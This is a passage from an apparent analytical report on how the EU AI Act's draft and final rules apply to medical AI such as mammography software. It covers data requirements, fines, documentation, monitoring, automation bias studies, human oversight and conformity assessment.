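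No provider could have gathered 100 cases of cancer for every group Potočnik and Fujs have in mind. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of smoking and four stages of cancer already make 96 combinations, which would have taken 9,600 cases. A provider would have had to choose the groups for which it had a medical or technical reason to expect a difference, such as women with dense breasts in mammography. It could have recorded the others as known gaps, which Article 10(2) would have required it to identify anyway. It is hard to say, without a technical standard, whether a notified body would have accepted its choice.

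### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider needs to know which patients belong to an ethnic minority to check whether its software misses more cancers among them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), ethnic origin and health are among the "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only on certain grounds. Age and sex are not special categories, so comparing the software's performance by age or sex is legally easier.

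Article 10(5) of the draft let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where strictly necessary to monitor, detect and correct bias. They had to protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, or encryption.

MedTech Europe welcomed Article 10(5), which would have let companies use health data to check their systems for bias, but found it too narrow. Scans are health data, so a company would have needed another legal ground, such as the patients' consent, to train a detector on them. Recital 41 stated that the draft did not provide a general ground for processing personal data. The Commission hoped that the planned European health data space would give developers easier access to health data.

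The AI Act kept the permission and attached detailed conditions. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must control access to the data it uses, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige any of these to look for bias. The European Union's legislators reasoned that bias can also result from what deployers do. They made the permission available before the high-risk rules start to apply, so that providers can prepare.

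The extension is useful for medicine because a hospital can now use its own patients' data to check whether a detector works equally well for different ethnic groups. But Article 4a forbids passing the sensitive data to anyone else, and a single hospital may see only ten relevant cancers in several years, as in the worked example. Hospitals could still combine totals, such as "nine of ten found", as long as nobody could identify a patient from them.

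### The highest fines

Article 71 set three maximum fines for companies. In each case the higher of the two amounts applied:

- €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, for using a banned practice or for breaching Article 10
- €20 million or 4%, for breaching any other requirement
- €10 million or 2%, for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

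The proposal put bad training data in the same top group of fines as social scoring. A manufacturer with a turnover of €1 billion risked up to €60 million for unrepresentative data and up to €40 million for software that no doctor could effectively supervise. For a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine under Article 10, which covered data, was six times its turnover. Such a fine was unlikely, because authorities would have had to consider the gravity of the breach and the size of the company, and member states had to take the survival of small providers into account. Severe fines for bad data can be defended because a flaw in the data affects every patient whose scan the software reads, but they were harder to defend while Article 10 demanded data without errors.

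Legislators reduced the penalty for breaching the data rules when they softened the wording. In the AI Act, only banned practices remain in the top group of fines, now set at a maximum of €35 million or 7%. Breaches of the data rules fall under the general maximum for high-risk systems, €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category, except when the fine is for a banned practice.

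### Technical documentation

Article 11 required the provider to complete a technical file before selling the product and to keep it up to date. Device makers already prepare such a file under Annex II of the MDR. It describes the device and its design, and contains the risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. The draft let them keep one file for both laws, with the contents of its Annex IV added. The additions included:

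- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- what the system optimises for, and which trade-offs the provider made
- any ready-made models from other companies, and how the provider changed them
- the computing resources used in development
- accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom the system would be used
- changes to the system that the provider had planned in advance
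- an assessment of the measures for human oversight
- dated and signed test reports

Some of these items would have given an assessor information that a conventional device file does not contain. In a screening programme, for example, more than 99% of the scans may be clear, so software that optimises for the share of correct answers can score over 99% by never reporting a cancer. A developer avoids this by making a missed cancer count for more than a false alarm during training. How much more is a medical judgement, which Annex IV would have required the developer to document.

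The entry on ready-made models covered the common practice of starting from a model that someone else has published. Portugal, in its comments to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), feared that researchers who upload models to public repositories might come under the law, and wanted internal research and development excluded. Providers had the opposite worry, because they would have had to document a component whose author owed them no information. The final AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to give providers the information they need, but it exempts most free and open-source components.

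Under the AI Act, small companies may submit the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps.

### Automatic logs

The MDR does not generally require devices to record their own operation, but Article 12 of the draft would have required high-risk AI to log events automatically while it ran. The level of logging would have had to suit the software's purpose, so that someone could trace how it had functioned and spot situations in which it might be dangerous.

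Suppose a woman learns that she has breast cancer a year after her mammogram was read as clear. A good log would let the hospital establish which version of the software read her scan, what score it gave, what threshold applied and whether it reported a poor image. The manufacturer may have updated the software several times since, so the hospital might be unable to reconstruct the result without a log.

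The Commission listed minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, so makers of medical AI would have had to work out what to log from standards and their product's intended purpose. Providers would have had to keep the logs under their control, and users would have had to keep the rest. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 products, of which 67 could run on a hospital's own computers and 70 in the cloud, including 54 that offered both. Either the hospital or the manufacturer could therefore have kept the same product's logs, depending on the installation.

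### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 required "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the product's life. The instructions for use had to state the product's accuracy and how the provider had measured it. The MDR already requires sufficient accuracy from diagnostic devices, reliable performance from software, and protection against unauthorised access.

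The Commission left "appropriate" undefined, which is reasonable for a law that covers both radiotherapy and recruitment. A sensitivity of 90% might be good for detecting small lung nodules but unacceptable for a test that decides whether a patient goes home. Article 15 did not require makers to compare their software with doctors doing the same task, or to compare doctors who use the software with those who do not, although these are the natural comparisons in medicine.

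The proposal also covered weaknesses specific to machine learning. An attacker might slip false examples into the training data, or alter an image in a way that a person would not notice but that changes the software's answer. Providers would have had to take measures against both where appropriate. They would also have had to guard against feedback loops in software that goes on learning after sale. If radiologists label new scans after seeing a detector's output, and the detector is then trained on those labels, it may learn its own mistakes as correct answers. The MDR has no specific rule on such feedback loops.

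### Quality management

A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products, and a record of who is responsible for each. Article 10 of the MDR requires device makers to have one. Most of the thirteen elements in Article 17 of the draft, such as design control, incident reporting and resource management, would have been familiar to them. The main addition was procedures for data, from collection and labelling to storage and deletion.

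Article 17 of the draft treated banks as meeting the quality-system requirement if they followed banking law's rules on internal governance, but it made no similar provision for companies that already had a quality system under the MDR. The AI Act later let these companies add the new elements to their existing system. The draft already required providers to fit the system to the size of their organisation, and the 2026 amendment adds that this applies in particular to smaller companies. The amendment also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version of the system, which was previously limited to the smallest firms.

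### Monitoring after sale

Article 61 required the provider to collect and analyse data on the product's performance for as long as it was in use, under a plan that formed part of the technical file. The MDR already requires a similar plan, along with periodic safety reports, at least yearly for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa. The draft let manufacturers build the new monitoring into their MDR monitoring, but it also required them to keep checking that the product met the draft's own requirements, including those on data and accuracy.

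Monitoring matters more for AI than for most devices because AI can get worse without any part of it breaking. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner or a screening programme invites younger women, the new images can differ from those used to train the software. Specialists call this data drift. Potočnik and Fujs want the monitoring system to raise an alert as soon as the difference is statistically significant.

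Changes in the images can show up quickly, but a fall in sensitivity takes much longer to detect. If a detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, a hospital would need to follow up about 100 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard. At 40 cancers a year, that would take two and a half years. The provider could find the problem sooner by combining results from many customers, which is a good argument for placing the duty on the provider. But hospitals would have to send it final diagnoses as well as complaints.

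Existing practice gives some reason to doubt that a legal duty to monitor would have been enough. Device manufacturers already had such a duty, but Potočnik and Fujs report that Dutch inspectors found inadequate monitoring at all 13 manufacturers they visited in 2023 and 2024, and that nearly half had no monitoring plan. Swiss inspectors found inadequate documentation at 19 of 27. All of these companies made class I devices, which no notified body normally checks, so the results may be worse than they would be for most medical AI.

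The Commission was to write a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation.

### How much evidence had makers published?

On 15 April 2021, six days before the Commission published the draft, van Leeuwen and colleagues published a survey of the radiology AI then on sale in Europe. They identified 100 CE-marked products from 54 companies and searched a medical database and the companies' websites for peer-reviewed studies of them. They found none for 64 of the products and 237 papers on the other 36.

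They graded the papers on a six-level scale. The lowest levels cover whether the software works technically and how accurate it is on its own. Level 3 covers whether it improves a radiologist's diagnosis, and the higher levels cover treatment, patients' health and costs to society. Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence at level 3 or higher. At least 32 were in class I under the old device law, which meant their makers had certified them without an outside assessor.

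Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the exercise with products on the market in March 2023. They found 639 papers and 173 products from 90 companies.

| | 2020 data | 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| No peer-reviewed evidence | 64% | 34% |
| Evidence on technical function or accuracy only | 18% | 35% |
| Evidence at level 3 or higher | 18% | 31% |
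| Papers independent of the manufacturer | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers with data from several centres | 30% | 41% |

The last three rows compare the 237 papers in the first survey with 421 that the second one added. The increase in studies from several centres was statistically significant, but the declines in independent and prospective studies were not. A prospective study follows patients from the start instead of running the software on old scans, so it gives a better idea of how the product works in practice. Products that had been on the market longer were more likely to have published evidence. Of the 85 products in both surveys, 81% had it by 2023, up from 39%. Some weaker products may be missing from the second survey because it left out those that companies had discontinued.

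The counts stop in March 2023, and Antonissen and colleagues note that large trials of AI in breast screening have appeared since. Narrower reviews suggest that the evidence is weaker in other areas. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* on a review that found little high-level clinical evidence for software that analyses lung nodules. For products that shorten MRI scans, *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI* (2025) counted only four articles, 19% of the total, that prospectively tested the effect on diagnosis.

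A product with no published studies may still have evidence behind it. The MDR requires clinical evidence for every device, but most of it is in a confidential file that doctors and researchers cannot read. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined what the public could learn about 14 radiology products in class IIb, scoring each against 55 questions about its purpose, development, testing, ethics and limits. The median score was 29.1%, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Companies disclosed where the training data came from for five of the 14 products, explained the labelling for three, and gave results for different demographic groups for five. These figures are rough, because a single researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each company's website.

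Annex IV would have required companies to document much of the information that Fehr and colleagues could not find. But this documentation was meant for notified bodies and authorities. Hospitals would have received the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and the draft's public database covered only the systems listed in Annex III, which left out nearly all medical devices. The draft would also have done little to produce studies at level 3 or above, because it required tests of the software's performance and left the question of patient benefit to the clinical evaluation under the MDR.

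## What would doctors and hospitals have had to do?

The draft required the company selling a medical AI system to design the controls for human oversight and explain them in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 14), and it required the hospital to put them into practice (Article 29). A hospital could therefore have supervised a product only as well as its design and instructions allowed. The company would have had no influence over how many radiologists were on duty or how tired they were.

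### The instructions for use

Article 13 required high-risk AI to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". It also listed what the instructions had to contain. For software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms, they would have covered:

- its intended purpose and its accuracy in testing
- circumstances that could make it less accurate, such as an unfamiliar make of scanner
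- foreseeable uses and misuses that could endanger patients
- how well it works for the groups of people it is meant for
- where appropriate, the kind of images it needs and facts about the data behind it
- changes that the provider had already planned
- the measures for human oversight, including any tools that help users interpret the results
- its expected lifetime, maintenance and updates

Device law already requires instructions that state a product's purpose, performance and risks. The proposal's clearest additions to these instructions were results for particular groups and oversight measures. Hospitals had good reason to want the group results, because the makers of most products Fehr and colleagues examined had not published any.

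Both the draft and the final version of Article 13 of the AI Act require information about the data sets only "when appropriate", so a company could argue that providing it is not appropriate. Potočnik and Fujs therefore seem optimistic in expecting the article to end vendors' secrecy about their data.

### Oversight by design

Under Article 14, people had to be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it was in use. The provider could build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. As far as the circumstances required, the measures had to enable the people in charge to:

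- fully understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it, for instance with a "stop" button

Nobody fully understands a large neural network, and the AI Act now calls for a proper understanding of the "relevant" capacities and limitations. A radiologist can easily override software that only marks a scan, because the radiologist still writes the report. Overriding is harder when the software acts first, as when a triage program moves a scan to the bottom of the list and delays a patient before any doctor has seen the image. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Radiology's recommendations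 on the AI Act, recommends classing such programs as high-risk, partly because they may put some groups of patients ahead of others.

The Commission asked for awareness of automation bias, but it did not ask providers to test whether users could resist it.

### The hospital's duties

Article 29 would have required a hospital to use and monitor an AI system according to its instructions, and to keep any logs that the hospital controlled. If the hospital controlled the input data, it would also have had to make sure the data suited the system's purpose. For example, a radiology department that changed its scanning settings would have had to check that the software could still handle the images. The hospital would also have had to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR required.

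If the hospital had reason to believe the system endangered patients even in normal use, the hospital would have had to suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor. It would also have had to stop using the system and report after a serious incident or a malfunction. One missed cancer would not necessarily have been a malfunction, since every detector misses some.

A hospital that changed a system's intended purpose would have become its provider under Article 28. If a company sold software to assist radiologists and a hospital let it read scans alone, the hospital would probably have taken on all of the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

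The draft did not specify who should supervise the software, what qualifications they needed or how much time they should have. Article 29(2) left hospitals free to organise their own staff. The final AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also report dangerous systems to the authorities as well as the provider, and keep logs for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which should mean a longer one for mammography, because six months would often be too short to trace a cancer missed in screening.

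These duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council excluded systems intended for public authorities from this exemption, and those systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Public hospitals may therefore have to make old software comply when private clinics do not.

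### Do radiologists notice when the software is wrong?

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is from 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

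| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Bad advice swayed even the most experienced readers, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to hospital practice. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the researchers simulated the AI. They also set its error rate at 30%. They compared bad advice only with good advice, so the results don't show how the same readers would have done without AI.

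*Automation bias in action*, a study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, compared how ten readers interpreted mammograms with and without a commercial AI product. The readers came from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms first without the software and then, six weeks later, with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which reported the results in July 2026, 14 of the 60 cases were cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (ten) without the software but only 39% (five or six) with it.

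In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the loss to a narrower visual search. The readers looked only slightly less closely at the cancers that the software had missed, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, each lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Reductions of 4% to 6% seem too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without the software. Some of them may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

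When readers used the software, they correctly cleared 39% of the 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. The software showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. The Nottingham test exaggerates the everyday risk because the researchers chose cases in which the software missed 14 of 40 cancers. All ten readers also read the mammograms without the software first, so the order may have affected the results.

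Experience may protect readers better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment on brain scans, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable when they read alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only three readers.

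Knowing about the risk of over-relying on AI may not be enough to prevent it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. This is a serious problem for Article 14, which relied on users to "remain aware" of the risk.

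Hospitals would also struggle to detect automation bias by counting how often doctors change their ratings after seeing the AI's output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they revised their assessments. When they changed a rating, they often said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they kept the rating but became more or less confident in it, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement, and a count of changed ratings would miss these cases.

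Radiologists can still do better with AI overall. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), they detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the software marks the right place but does harm when it misses the cancer. If the software missed 10 of 100 cancers, readers at the Nottingham rates would find about seven of those 10 without it and four with it. They would still find more cancers overall if it helped them find four more of the other 90.

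### When AI replaces one of two readers

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could do part of this work. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to either the usual double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists could see the software's marks.

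Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and raised no more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which screening had missed, were 12% less common with AI. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, calls this decrease significant, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers did show, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

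The trial is much better evidence about patients than the laboratory experiments, because its results include any harm from automation bias. But a radiologist read every mammogram, and the main results do not separate how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes from how often the software caught theirs. A single reader of low-risk mammograms also has a difficult task because cancers are rare among them, and the Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more cancers as the disease becomes rarer.

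Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested replacing one of the two readers with AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports that one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but 38% more cases went to a further discussion. Radiologists seem to have trusted the software too little in those discussions. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. For every 1,000 women flagged, that works out to about ten cancers found through the AI's flags and about five through the single radiologist's.

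Greater suspicion of machines can also help. *Human–AI interaction* reported its own experiment, in which either AI or a person gave the first of two readings. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the error came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms.

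Article 14 did not define oversight for cases where software replaces one of the two radiologists reading a mammogram. Two radiologists check each other and settle disagreements by discussion. If the software and the one remaining radiologist both clear a mammogram, no one else reviews it. The European Commission proposed requiring at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, but it proposed nothing similar for medicine.

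It is even less clear whether software could have cleared mammograms without any radiologist. Article 14 required that people be able to oversee the system but did not expressly require them to check every result. A hospital could have argued that it only had to track overall performance and stop the software if performance deteriorated. But the article also required that overseers be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which is impossible if they never see the case. This makes the stricter reading, that someone must see every case, more convincing. Radiation law also separately gives practitioners responsibility for medical exposures.

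A hospital's ability to stop using the software also depends on having enough staff to work without it. If a screening programme used a 44% reduction in reading workload to employ fewer readers, returning to double reading would increase the remaining readers' workload by 79%. Few departments could take on that much extra work at short notice, although Article 29 might have required them to suspend the software that day.

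### Did the software have to explain itself?

Article 13 left the meaning of "interpret" open to dispute. On a strict reading, radiologists cannot interpret a mark on a scan without knowing why the software put it there. Providers would then have needed models whose reasoning people could follow, or at least a tool that explained each result. The Commission's complaints about opaque AI support this reading. On a looser reading, users needed only to know what the output meant and when to distrust it.

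The modest view fits the draft better. Article 13 was about interpreting the output, and its list of what the instructions had to contain did not include reasons for individual results. In recital 47, the Commission asked for "a certain degree of transparency" and required documentation and instructions. A duty to use only interpretable models would also have kept most image-reading AI off the market, and nothing in the proposal suggests the Commission wanted this.

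Legislators kept the main requirement in the text of *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They added that the instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". The preamble goes further in *Recital 72*, on the same website, under which deployers should be able to understand how the system works. But this is only a recital, so the modest view remains safer.

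The usual explanation tool in radiology is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025) reviewed 38 articles and found that heatmaps can be diffuse or misleading. Few of the articles covered explanation tools, and fewer still examined how these tools fit into clinical work.

An experiment in Milan gives some evidence that heatmaps reduce automation bias. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases without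 heatmaps and in about 17% with them. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps last, after they had seen the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Pesapane, who led that experiment, warns that heatmaps show "where, not why" and can make a wrong result more convincing. He wants radiologists to form their own opinion before they open the AI's output, and to ask which patients, scanners and years the training data came from. He also warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

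The chance that a flagged woman has cancer depends on how common cancer is among the patients. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the software flags 90% of them and 8% of the healthy women. It will flag five or six women with cancer and about 80 without, so about one flag in 16 will be right. In a clinic for women with symptoms, where cancer is more common, a flag would be much more likely to be right. Under Article 13, hospitals would have received the accuracy figures but not this calculation. Thomas Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that software could reduce automation bias by showing the probability of each output.

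Kotter and colleagues recommend "model cards", short documents that describe how a model was developed, what it can do and where it fails. The cards include the age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data. A radiologist choosing software for a particular hospital would probably learn more from a model card than from a heatmap.

### Training and time

The European Society of Radiology's working group accepted the principle of human oversight but doubted that hospitals knew how to provide it. Kotter and colleagues want rules that define the professional role of the person overseeing each application, and want that person to be trained in the task the AI performs. They also call for research on how much mental load radiologists can bear before their oversight fails, and for ways to measure the quality of oversight. The draft included no way to measure that quality,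 so a hospital could have formally met its duties even if its radiologist approved every AI result.

They also worry that radiologists who rely on AI for years may lose the ability to work without it, which would harm patients when the software failed or was unavailable. Kotter and colleagues propose regular training and re-certification, "with or without AI". Testing radiologists without AI would be more useful, since it would reveal lost skills that go unnoticed while the software works well. It would also take time from departments that often buy AI because they are short of radiologists. Oversight takes time as well. In the Nottingham experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases the software had not marked and 34 seconds for those with four or more marks.

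Monitoring would add more work for hospitals, including supplying final diagnoses. Potočnik and Fujs point out that software usually does worse in clinics than in its makers' tests, but they found that regulators had not agreed on how monitoring should work. Kotter and colleagues think individual departments lack the resources for it and want shared infrastructure, possibly built on the European health data space. Under Article 29 of the draft, the amount of work would have depended on the provider's instructions, so it could have differed greatly between two hospitals using similar products from different companies. Pesapane suggests a simpler way to start, in which the department writes one line whenever the radiologist and the software disagree. After a year, the department would have a record of where the product fails on its own patients.

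The draft contained no general duty to train staff. Article 9(4) came closest, requiring providers to consider the knowledge and training they could expect users to have and, where appropriate, to train them. Legislators added a duty of "AI literacy" to the final AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to do what they can to ensure that their staff know enough about AI for their work.

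The 2026 amendment weakened this duty. Hospitals must now "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council decided that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The change makes less difference for high-risk medical AI, because hospitals will still have to assign competent, trained people to oversee it.

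## How would conformity assessment have worked for a medical AI product?

Under Article 43(3) of the draft, the notified body would have checked the requirements for high-risk AI (Articles 8 to 15) as part of the MDR or IVDR assessment, and the draft created no separate certificate for medical AI.

A manufacturer would have needed only one technical file, one CE marking and one declaration of conformity (Article 48(3)) to cover both the MDR and the AI Act. The MDR lets national authorities authorise a device that has not completed its assessment if public health or patient safety requires it, and Article 47(6) of the draft would have extended this exception to the AI requirements.

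The European Commission wrote in recital 63 that the AI requirements should not change the method or structure of assessments under product law. For most class IIb devices, that method is set out in Article 52 of the MDR. The notified body examines the technical file of at least one representative device from each group of similar products, and samples others in later years. A company with four similar image readers might therefore have put three on sale before any outsider looked at their training data. Yet Annex VII of the draft, parts of which also applied, required the notified body to examine the technical documentation and did not mention sampling. The Commission did not resolve this conflict, which matters more for AI than for most hardware because two programs of the same design can behave very differently after training on different data.

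Article 43(3) brought Articles 8 to 15 into the assessment but left out Article 17, on quality management, which was in another chapter. The omission looks accidental. A notified body would have audited the company's quality system under the MDR but would have had no express mandate to check the elements that Article 17 added. The 2026 amendment filled this gap, and the European Parliament and Council called the change a technical correction.

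### What the notified body could inspect

Device law already let notified bodies ask for further tests. Article 43(3) gave them wider powers over medical AI by applying four rules from Annex VII:

- The notified body had full access to the training and test data, including by remote connection.
- It could demand more evidence or tests, and had to run its own tests if the provider's did not satisfy it.
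- It could see the source code if it needed to and gave reasons for its request.
- If the training data fell short, the provider had to retrain the system before applying again, and the notified body had to explain what was wrong with the data.

Access to the data was probably the most valuable of these powers, because some faults do not show in a written file. Suppose a company tests its cancer-detection software on 1,000 women with cancer and reports that it detected 902 cases, or 90.2%. An assessor with access to the data discovers that 200 of these women also have older scans in the training set. The software detected cancer in 198 of them, but in only 704 of the other 800, or 88%. Hospitals will mostly use the software on women whose scans it has never processed, so 88% is the better estimate.

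An assessor would usually have learned little from source code about what a neural network detects, because that depends mainly on millions of numerical weights that the network acquires in training and the code does not contain. The code does show how the company prepared its images and divided its data.

Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that assessors would struggle to find and trace errors in a model they did not understand. It recommended that providers make high-risk systems explainable enough to avoid this problem. An explanation would help an assessor find the cause of an error, but anyone with scans the detector has not seen can count its errors without one. Such scans may be harder to obtain than explanations. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act*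 (2025) notes that notified bodies may need independent, well-documented data for their own tests, and that the European health data space will not be fully running in time to supply it.

The Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act would have removed all four rules for medical devices and other regulated products. BSI (2026), a certification company and notified body, objected that without them, bias and gaps in the data could go undetected. BSI earns fees from such assessments, but the example of the 200 women suggests that it was right. The Parliament and Council kept the rules. According to Team-NB, the AI Act allows a notified body to look inside the system itself only if tests and audits are not sufficient.

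### A mammogram reader, step by step

Suppose the draft had become law as written, and a small company wants to sell software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms.

The company first defines the intended purpose, which here is to mark screening mammograms of women aged 50 to 69 for radiologists who still read every image. A broader purpose would require more evidence, for instance on women in their forties, who tend to have denser breasts. If the purpose is too narrow, hospitals may use the product outside it. The company also has to be careful with its advertising, because promoting the software as a replacement for one of the radiologists would change the intended purpose.

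The company then works out the device class. It argues for class IIb on the grounds that a missed cancer can cause a serious decline in health, but a radiologist also reads every scan. The notified body may cite the MDCG's cancer example and insist on class III. In that case, the notified body would examine every product's file, and the company may need more clinical evidence than it has collected.

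Next the company needs a notified body, and it may apply to only one at a time. The body must be designated for medical software and must have passed a check of its AI expertise. If few bodies have passed, the company will have to wait.

The company also has to choose which standards to follow. It can use ISO 14971 for risk management, but no harmonised standard covers the AI requirements, so it has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical file. It might test its software on 100 cancers from an ethnic minority, only to learn that the notified body expected 400, and no text specifies how many are enough. If the company has trained and tested the software on data from the setting where people will use it, Article 42 presumes that the data suit that setting. This helps a company that has Danish scans and sells only to the Danish screening programme, but is less useful to one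 that wants to sell in all 27 member states.

The company then submits its technical file. Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025) reports that incomplete files lead to extra rounds of review and questions, which delay products and take up specialists' time at the notified bodies.

Auditors visit the company to check that it follows its written procedures. They might pick one mammogram and ask who labelled it, whether anyone changed the label later, and why. A company that bought its labelled images from a contractor may be unable to answer.

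To review the data, the assessors connect to the company's server. The scans came from three hospitals, and one hospital's contract forbids the company to show that hospital's scans to anyone else. The GDPR also applies, because mammograms are health data. Team-NB expects secure access and the necessary data protection agreements to be demanding for both sides. If the assessors find that the training data lack images from an older scanner that many clinics still use, the company must collect such images, retrain the software and apply again. This may be the most expensive failure for a start-up, because it comes after most of the other work.

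If the notified body finds that the product meets the requirements, it issues a certificate. The company then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and can sell the software throughout the EU. By signing, the company takes responsibility for compliance, which the certificate does not shift to the notified body. The company must also ship the same version that the notified body examined. If the notified body refuses the certificate, it must give reasons, and the member state must provide an appeal procedure.

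After the sale, the company monitors the software's performance, and the notified body audits the company at least once a year. If hospitals do not pass on later diagnoses, the company may not notice a fall in sensitivity. If the notified body finds that the software no longer meets the requirements, it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Certificates for medical devices also expire after five years. Taylor (2026) reports in *Euro Roundup* that the Commission has since proposed to replace that limit with periodic reviews.

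### Updates after approval

Software companies may release several updates a year, and fully assessing each one would be unworkable. Article 43(4) required a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", which Recital 66 describes as a change that may affect compliance with the law or a change of intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, for example, would not require a new assessment.

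Systems that keep learning after sale were harder to fit into this scheme because they change without a new release. The Commission's proposal would have let providers describe future changes, and their effect on performance, in the technical file. If the notified body had assessed them, those changes would not have counted as a substantial modification.

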